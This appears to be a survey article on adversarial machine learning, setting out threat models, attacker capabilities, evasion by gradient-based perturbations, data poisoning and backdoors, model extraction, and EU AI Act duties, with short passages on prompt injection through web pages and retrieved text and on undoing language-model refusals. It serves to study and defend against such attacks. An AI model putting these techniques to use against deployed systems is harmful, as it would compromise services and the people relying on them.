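# Adversarial Robustness across the Security and Privacy of Deep Learning: Threat Models and Open Problems

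## What is being attacked: how a model is trained and used

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the current work concerns deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. But an attacker can pursue the same goal with either kind of attack. For example, someone who wants a company's model can try to copy it through its answers or read it out of the memory of the machine that runs it.

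### The model as a function

A model is a function. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as the label "cat". Nobody writes the rule that connects the two. A developer fixes the general form of the function and leaves many numbers in it open; these numbers are the parameters, or weights ($w$), and training sets them. In a neural network the form is a stack of layers of artificial neurons. Bae, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning*, give the formula for one neuron:

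$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i\Big)$$

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result becomes an input to the next layer.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer usually gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score. The scores are commonly scaled so that they are positive and add up to one. A photograph might get 0.55 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". Some services return the scores, while others return only the label. An attacker would much rather have the scores, because they can be used to tell that this photograph is close to being classified as a dog, and whether a small change has moved it closer.

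Training needs examples with known answers, pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how wrong an output is. Squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$, is a common choice. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, state the learning problem as a search for the function with the smallest total loss on the training set, among all the functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the chosen form allows:

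$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

For a neural network the search runs by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_w J(w)$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the total loss $J$ would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves every weight a small step the other way, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step, and repeats this until the loss is low enough:

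$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w J(w)$$

Anyone who has the model's weights can hold them fixed, apply the same calculus to the input, and work out which pixels to change, and in which direction, to increase the loss. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe this as the idea behind their early attacks on nonlinear classifiers.

### From data to a working classifier

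Building a model starts with collecting and labeling data. The model is then trained, tested on examples that were not used in training, and deployed, when it starts to receive new inputs without labels. An attacker can corrupt the data before training, which is called poisoning, or change an input after deployment, which is called evasion. The weights of a deployed model often stay fixed, but spam filters and intrusion detectors keep retraining on recent traffic. Barreno and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this retraining to shift the model gradually, in a way that may be hard to detect.

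The people who supply the training examples matter as much as the learning algorithm. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song studied systems that learn to recognise network worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. A worm's author writes the samples from which the detector learns, and so acts as what they call a "malicious teacher". Most learning algorithms assume that examples come from a neutral source such as nature, or even from a helpful teacher. Newsome and colleagues found that the worm's author could ruin the detector even when every sample was correctly labelled.

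### From web text to an agent

A large language model is also a function that takes text as input. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model returns a score for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Developers train these models in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models whose pre-training data include web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages. Some of the six were trained on about 22 trillion tokens, far too many for anyone to check by hand. Frontier developers now add a midtraining stage, about which they have published little. *Priming Base Models for Agentic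 Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from NVIDIA for this stage, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens in long sequences. Most of the data are code repositories, commit histories, build logs and other records of real software work, with a small share of recorded agent sessions.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, of much higher quality. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as their example. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use fine-tuning to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Capabilities from pre-training may remain in the model's weights, which is why attackers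 try to undo the refusals.

A developer can publish a model's finished weights, which gives everyone full control of a copy, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Often another company builds the product. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. It may add a document store from which the software fetches relevant passages for each question. It may also turn the model into an agent by letting its output trigger tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeding the results back as input. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. For example, a web page that an agent opens can contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

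### Training without collecting the data

Photographs and typed messages on phones are useful training data, but their owners have good reasons not to share them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the data on the devices and named the approach federated learning. A central server sends the model's current weights to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back only an update, meaning its new weights or the change in them. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and starts another round. Because each client takes many training steps per round, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronising after every step.

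*Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "cross-device" systems, whose clients are devices such as phones, from "cross-silo" systems, in which hospitals, banks or universities train a model together on records they don't want to share. The difference matters for security because a hospital in a consortium is identifiable and has something to lose if it misbehaves, unlike one phone among many.

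Keeping the raw data with the clients does not fully protect it, because someone who intercepts an update can sometimes recover training examples from it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) therefore lists further precautions, including sending only minimal updates, combining them in memory, and using cryptography or protected hardware to hide them from various parties in the system. The server never sees what a client trained on, and a malicious client can send any update it likes. Vassilev and colleagues name federated learning as one of the two settings where this direct tampering with a model is most common. The other is the supply chain, where a developer takes a ready-made model from a third party.

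### Average case and worst case

Test accuracy is an average. It estimates how often a model is right on inputs that come from the same source as its training data, and it predicts future performance only if that source stays the same. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity. An attacker breaks it on purpose, by choosing the input. The two quantities look alike on paper:

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \qquad \text{worst case: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+r),y)\Big]$$

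Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, $r$ is a change to the input and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

A model can classify every image in a set correctly and still get all of them wrong after small changes chosen to fool it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose brightness ranged from 0 to 1. One network got 1.64% of the test digits wrong and made no mistakes on the training digits. They then searched for a small change to each image that would flip its label. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel cut the network's accuracy on the training digits from 100% to 0%. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. In a separate illustration,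 the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

The gap comes mostly from the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes it mainly to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, an effect that can be seen in a single neuron. Suppose the neuron has 784 inputs and every weight has the same size $m$, some positive and some negative. If every pixel changes by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the neuron's sum typically moves by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{784} \times m = 1.4m$. If each direction instead matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the sum moves by $0.05 \times 784 \times m = 39.2m$. This is 28 times as far, though each pixel has changed by the same amount. Random sampling, including drawing a test set, almost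 never finds such a combination, but an attacker can compute it directly from the gradient.

A model with a better test score can be less robust. The most robust of the six models in the digit experiments was a linear classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights. Reducing its accuracy to zero took changes of 0.14 per pixel, but it also got 20% of the ordinary test digits wrong. Six small models can't establish a general rule. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may fall behind others as the attack gets stronger.

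Worst-case performance is also much harder to measure. Researchers can't try every permitted change, so they run the best attack they have, and the true worst-case performance may be lower than what they measure. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. The most aggressive evasion its designers could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the classifier's nonlinear form made it robust. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers, and the same two researchers later used a gradient-based attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

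### Integrity, availability and privacy

Security researchers usually sort attacks by the property that the attacker violates, such as integrity or availability. In an integrity violation of a spam filter, a spammer gets a message through but the filter otherwise works normally. In an availability violation, the filter makes so many mistakes that it is useless. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this to a real filter, SpamBayes, with control of only 1% of its training messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives two motives for such an attack. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. An unscrupulous business could also use the attack to stop a competitor from receiving orders.

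The third property is privacy, which an attacker violates by using the filter's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. The 2006 taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues had only integrity and availability, although they mentioned in the same paper that a classifier's boundary might reveal facts about its training set. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a category five years later. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include theft of the model itself. They also count inputs that make a model slow or expensive to run as attacks on availability.

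For generative models they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker is a user who wants the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. The model may run perfectly and give the user exactly what they asked for, while somebody else is harmed.

### From spam filters to language models

In 1988 Kearns and Li studied the theory of learning from maliciously chosen errors. Their bound implies that a learner that must keep its error rate under 10% can in general tolerate an attacker who controls at most about 9% of the training examples. Practical work began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Research on worm detection, including work by Newsome and colleagues, showed that attackers could also mislead a detector through its training data.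 In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure. They offered a taxonomy of attacks and a list of open problems rather than a yes or no, and called their section on defences speculative.

Research on these attacks reached deep learning in 2013, from two directions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online later, were trying to evade security software. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks learn. They expected that only a visible change to an image would change its label, but found that an almost invisible one was enough. The literature then grew quickly, and NIST counted more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the attention has since moved to language models, and Rando, Zhang and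 colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that the move has helped. Misclassified images are easy to define and count, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything. The older problem of small changes to images is, by their account, still largely unsolved.

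## How a threat model is written

A threat model is a description of an attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources. Every claim that a system is secure depends on one, even if nobody writes it down, because no system is secure against an attacker who can do anything. For example, an attacker who can overwrite a model's weights can change its outputs without crafting an adversarial input.

For example, a clinic rents a scan-reading model from a cloud service. The clinic uploads a chest scan and gets back a label, "suspicious" or "clear", with a score between 0 and 1, but never sees the model's weights. The developer trained the model on labelled scans bought from hospitals and runs it on a cloud company's machines. A patient, a hospital, another customer and an engineer at the cloud company could all attack this service, but they would target different parts of it, and a defence against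 one of them may offer no protection against the others.

### Goal, stage, capability, knowledge and budget

NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 (Vassilev and colleagues) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as the clinic's, the goal is to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates targeted attacks, which aim for one particular error, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any error. This distinction would matter for a model that names one of twenty diseases, but not for the clinic's model, which has two labels and so only one possible wrong answer for each input.

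The stage is either training, as in poisoning, or deployment, as in evasion and most attempts to get information out of a model. What the attacker can do at each stage depends on six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker adds or alters records that the model learns from, as a hospital that sells scans to the developer could.
- Model control: the attacker changes the weights, either directly or by sending a malicious update in federated learning.
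- Testing data control: the attacker changes the inputs that the deployed model receives, as a patient who brings in scans on a disc could.
- Label control: the attacker decides which answer goes with a training record. NIST calls this entry "label limit", because some attacks have to manage without it. In clean-label poisoning the attacker supplies the scans, but somebody else labels them.
- Source code control: the attacker alters the training program or one of the libraries it loads, which are often open source.
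- Query access: the attacker sends inputs and sees labels or scores.

Some attacks require more than one capability. A backdoor attack, for example, usually requires control of both the training and test data. A hospital that plants a trigger in its training scans gains nothing until someone submits a new scan with the trigger, so it needs an accomplice at a clinic that uses the model.

An attacker's knowledge is described at three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for Vassilev and colleagues includes the training data as well as the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to query it. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights, or has the weights but not the training data. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes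 black-box attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its labels.

Levels of attacker knowledge such as "grey-box" are loosely defined, so two papers that use the same term may describe quite different attackers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) studied attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found that what attackers know is so rarely treated formally that threat models are hard to compare.

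An attacker's budget often determines whether an attack is worth worrying about, though it has no heading of its own in the NIST taxonomy. Depending on the attack, the budget may be the size of the change to an input, the share of the training data that the attacker can alter, the number of queries, or money. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, propose cost as an additional dimension, since attackers act only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that a defence doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks cost more than they are worth.

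### The attacker's best move

Together these parts define an optimisation problem. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that the attacker's capabilities and budget permit, and let $D(a)$ be the damage that an action $a$ does, measured by the attacker's goal. The attacker looks for the most damaging permitted action:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} D(a)$$

For a patient who alters a scan $x$, the set $\mathcal{A}$ could contain every change $r$ with $\|r\| \le \varepsilon$, and the damage is the loss $\ell(f(x+r),y)$. For a rival firm that wants to copy the model, $\mathcal{A}$ contains every series of at most $q$ queries, and the damage is the share of new scans on which the copy agrees with the original.

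The hospital has a harder problem, because its tampering does damage only after the developer has trained a model on the result:

$$\max_{S' :\, d(S,S') \le k} \mathrm{Err}(f_{S'}), \qquad f_{S'} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{(x_i,y_i) \in S'} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the clean training set, $S'$ is the set after tampering, $d$ is the number of records in which the two differ, and $\mathrm{Err}$ is the error rate on ordinary scans. The hospital would have to train a whole model on one version of $S'$ to find out exactly how well that version works.

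The attacker's knowledge affects how close they can get to $a^{*}$, but it does not change $\mathcal{A}$. An attacker with the weights can compute which pixels to change, while one who sees only labels has to work this out from many queries, but a patient normally gets one scan and one answer.

Extra options or knowledge can never make the best attack weaker, because an attacker can ignore them. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to check published results, some of which show a defence doing better against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks. They call this pattern hardness inversion, and it is a sign that the white-box test was incomplete, for example because the search got stuck.

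The formula's realism depends on the choice of $\mathcal{A}$. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of restrictions on the attacker. Under the strictest, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. A looser rule allows visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes. In other cases the attacker makes the input from scratch, and it only has to look normal to a guard or carry a payload such as a spammer's advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with its face scanner has no restrictions on the input. Attacks on language models tend towards this end of the range, since a prompt can be any text.

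It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on a method first, a defender can collect examples of it and train a model on them. Most research on defences assumes that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then designs an adaptive attack against it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Researchers usually assume the attacker can see everything. Ahmed and colleagues trace this assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

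White-box research goes further than Kerckhoffs, who allowed the defender one secret, the key. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep using the same cipher. A classifier has nothing that works like a key. Its developer could train a new model with new weights, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that inputs that fool one model often fool others trained on the same data.

They also think the white-box assumption overstates what most attackers have. Normally only an insider would have a commercial model's weights and training data, while companies mostly worry about outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues call white-box attacks mostly impractical against commercial systems, which keep their models behind layers of ordinary security, and recommend strengthening those layers. At the clinic, the developer has the weights and the cloud operator may be able to get them, but the patient and the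 rival firm don't have them. If the developer had published the weights, everyone would have white-box access.

### Six attackers at one clinic

The table applies the parts of a threat model to six people or organisations that might attack the clinic's service.

| Attacker | Wants | Can touch | Knows | Attack class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A particular reading, such as "suspicious" to support an insurance claim | Their own scan before the clinic uploads it | Very little, perhaps the product's name | Evasion |
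| Data supplier | Errors on certain scans, or a generally worse model | The scans it sells, and perhaps their labels | Its own data and the general training method | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Rival firm | A working copy of the model | The query service, as a paying customer | Published descriptions, and similar scans of its own | Model extraction |
| Curious customer | To find out whether a certain person's scan was in the training data | The query service | That person's scan | Membership inference |
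| Cloud operator | The patients' scans or the developer's weights | The machine's software, memory and network traffic | Anything on the machine that is not encrypted or shielded | Reading memory, side channels |
| Person with physical access | The scans, the weights, or the keys that protect them | Chips, memory modules, cables and power supply | Public documents about the hardware | Hardware tampering, side channels |

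The rival firm and the curious customer have the same access to the service, and each of their queries may look like ordinary use, but they differ in how many queries they need. Copying a model usually takes many queries, whereas most membership inference attacks, according to Grosse and colleagues, assume a single query for each record being tested. A limit of 100 queries a day could seriously hamper the rival without affecting the customer.

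One person can also hold several of these positions, or move between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes seven attacker models for systems built on language models and stresses that they overlap. An attacker may begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public web page, wait for the system to retrieve it, and use the resulting behaviour to gain further access. One of the seven has no account on the system and only writes text that the system will later read. If the clinic added a language model that summarises referral letters, anyone who writes such a letter would belong in the table.

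### Whom each literature trusts

No single research community studies all six attackers. The NIST taxonomy, for example, leaves the security of the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Its six attacker capabilities therefore include sending queries and changing data, weights or code, but not reading a machine's memory, which is what the cloud operator would do.

Researchers in hardware security start with the machine's operator. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, surveyed more than 140 works, mostly about trusted execution environments (TEEs), the shielded parts of a processor. They distinguish the owners of the data, the model and the computing platform, and treat the platform's owner as untrusted because it fully controls the machine. At the clinic, the developer wants to hide the weights from the clinic and the operator,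 while the clinic wants to hide patients' scans from the operator and perhaps from the developer too. Duy and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks on a model's integrity, so their survey has nearly the opposite scope to NIST's taxonomy.

The two fields therefore make opposite assumptions about what to trust. Researchers who study adversarial inputs trust the machine to run the model faithfully and keep its secrets, but they distrust the people who supply the inputs. Researchers who study shielded hardware distrust the machine's owner, and mostly assume that a correctly executed model gives a good answer. A shielded processor would keep the patient's altered scan secret from the cloud company and run the model as the developer intended, but it would still return the wrong label.

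The two problems also affect each other. If the operator copies the weights and passes them on, a patient who had only black-box access gains white-box access. Whether a white-box attack is realistic therefore depends on platform security.

### How realistic are the usual assumptions?

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners about who could access their training data, models, inputs and outputs. Each of the six attacks studied was possible against some of their systems, but research generally assumed more access than attackers would get. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave access to the inputs, with or without access to the model. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all.

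They also compared the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that respondents' systems allow:

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
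| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents did not answer this question. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the middle of the range, while real systems allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. This is true, but it makes the mismatch look bigger than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries works just as well on a service with no limit. Such an attack is possible against the 24% of systems in the sample that allow at least 1,000 queries.

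The gap is clearer for poisoning. Most of the papers in the comparison assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and nearly all the rest assumed more. Among respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 30.3% used no data from public sources. Some took more than half of their data from public sources, but an attacker could corrupt only part of that, since nobody controls all the public sources at once. Ready-made models may be an easier route for an attacker. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a model from somebody else.

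These answers are self-reported, and most respondents were in Europe or North America. The study also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about today's chatbots and agents.

Gilmer and colleagues complain instead that researchers restrict attackers too much. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small budget $\varepsilon$. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to stay undetectable in this way, and found none. Researchers' favourite example is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car.

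An equally simple option for the patient at the clinic is to hand in somebody else's scan. No defence against small pixel changes would help, but checking whose scan it is might.

Even a very small $\varepsilon$ is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it requires a large $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own budget of 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

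In the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes a mistake. If a clinic's model misreads 2% of ordinary scans, an attacker with 100 genuine scans to choose from would expect it to misread about two of them. Many defences raise a model's ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

Evtimov and colleagues reached similar conclusions after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Unsophisticated attacks were more likely than carefully optimised ones, and just as hard to stop. The weakness was often in the code that combined several models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed it. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. A service that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can therefore gain a good deal of protection without improving the model.

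The two main criticisms of threat models are that researchers give the attacker too much access (Grosse and colleagues) and that they allow the attacker too few actions (Gilmer and colleagues). Both criticisms are right about the standard setup, in which the attacker has the model's full weights but may not make a change that anybody would notice. A defence that passes this test has withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but it has not been tested against one who can make noticeable changes.

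### The case for worst cases

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify these attacks as a way to test systems and defences against the worst possible adversary. If a defence holds against everything in $\mathcal{A}$ when the attacker knows the whole system, it also holds against any attacker who has the same options but knows less. A defence that relies on a secret has to be reassessed whenever part of the secret gets out.

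Secrets do leak, sometimes through other attacks in the table. A rival that makes a good copy of the clinic's model can examine the copy's weights freely, and many black-box attacks similarly prepare inputs on a substitute model. Limits on access can also change quickly. Grosse and colleagues note that a query limit is easy to add, and warn that a security assessment should not rely on a setting that somebody can change.

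Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with part of it in print. His co-authors had suggested that models that make more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can easily find them and use them repeatedly, perhaps against many different models. One simple gradient-based attack reliably finds errors in most undefended models, although the inputs it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

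He argued that it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are, so developers should estimate how often attacks will happen. In one comparison, a more robust model was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That rate is implausibly high for patients tampering with scans at a clinic, but low for a spam filter, which faces spammers all day.

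Researchers have strong reasons to assume the worst case about an attacker's knowledge, because secrecy is fragile and a test against a fully informed attacker also covers attackers who know less. These reasons don't justify limiting the attacker to invisible changes. A researcher who sets that limit needs evidence about a real system or an openly scientific purpose. Goodfellow, for example, defended work on small changes as basic research that may eventually help security.

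### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes defending against some of these attack classes a legal duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A separate paragraph of the article covers accidental errors and faults, although research on robustness covers both these and deliberate attacks, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

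This list clearly covers the patient and the data supplier. It is less clear whether it covers the rival firm, the curious customer and the cloud operator, because the article does not define "confidentiality attacks". The article also does not mention prompt injection by name.

Article 15 does not contain a threat model either. It sets no level of attacker knowledge or budget that a system must withstand, and requires only solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because access differs so much between systems that not every attack applies to every system. Technical standards should provide more detail. One draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats the article's list and is meant to supply objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate.

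The duties do not apply yet, partly because such standards have been delayed. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites these delays and slow preparations by national authorities. According to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

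The clinic's model would most likely have until August 2028. Industry groups lobby for medical devices to follow only their own sector's rules, but the 2026 amendment did not exempt the devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The amendment does let the Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes, would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

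## Altered inputs to a trained classifier

Most research on evasion, the patient's kind of attack, allows only small changes to an input. The attacker starts from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the model's loss the most:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

If the model mislabels $x+\delta^{*}$, that input is an adversarial example. The attacker may choose any input in a region around $x$ called the ε-ball. A model classifies $x$ robustly if it gives the right label everywhere in that region, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies robustly.

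Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attacks used to measure it may miss some of the classifier's errors (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

### Measuring the size of a change

The $p$ in the formula stands for the way of measuring distance. Researchers mostly use three measures:

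$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first looks only at the pixel that changed most, the second is ordinary straight-line distance, and the third adds up all the changes.

The most common test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to about 3% of the full range. The usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker change a single number by half the range or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each.

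ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for it is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also tests with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 75.

Like a one-pixel shift, a color change can look harmless yet fall outside the usual perturbation budgets. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), shifting an image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness can reduce a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

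### How small changes add up

Small changes add up in a linear score just as they do in a single neuron, so a change of 3% per pixel can be enough. Suppose that a model computes its score for "dog" as $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with 3,072 weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each one that has a negative weight. Every change now pushes the score up, and the total is

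$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.017.

The effect of adding 0.96 to a score depends on how close the decision was. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding 0.96 to one class's score multiplies the odds of that class by about 2.6. If a model gave a photograph a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", adding 0.96 to the "dog" score would change the probabilities to about 0.33 for "cat" and 0.64 for "dog".

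A deep network behaves like this only over short distances. An attacker with the weights therefore moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single large step in 2014. Several small steps are usually more damaging, because the attacker can adjust direction when the gradient changes.

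### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can craft the altered image on a substitute model, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that single-step examples transferred somewhat better than multi-step ones. A likely reason is that taking many steps fits the change to the details of one model. The attack that works best on a model the attacker can see may therefore not be the best choice when the weights are hidden.

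The attacker can instead query the target itself and keep the changes that move its score toward the wrong label. This needs no substitute model, but it takes many queries.

Both methods assume that the attacker can set pixel values exactly. Someone who attaches a printed pattern to a road sign lacks this control because the camera sees the pattern from changing distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. The attack was developed without inside knowledge of the system, and the paper reports it as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

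Five years later, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems but failed against others, and overall success was much lower than results on academic models had suggested. One probable reason is that commercial systems commonly remember signs by location, so they don't have to recognise the same sign again in every frame. This should make real signs harder to hide, but it may make fake ones easier to plant.

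Physical evasion attacks have worked against commercial products, but success against one system is weak evidence that others are vulnerable. A misread sign also doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since a car has other sensors and usually a driver.

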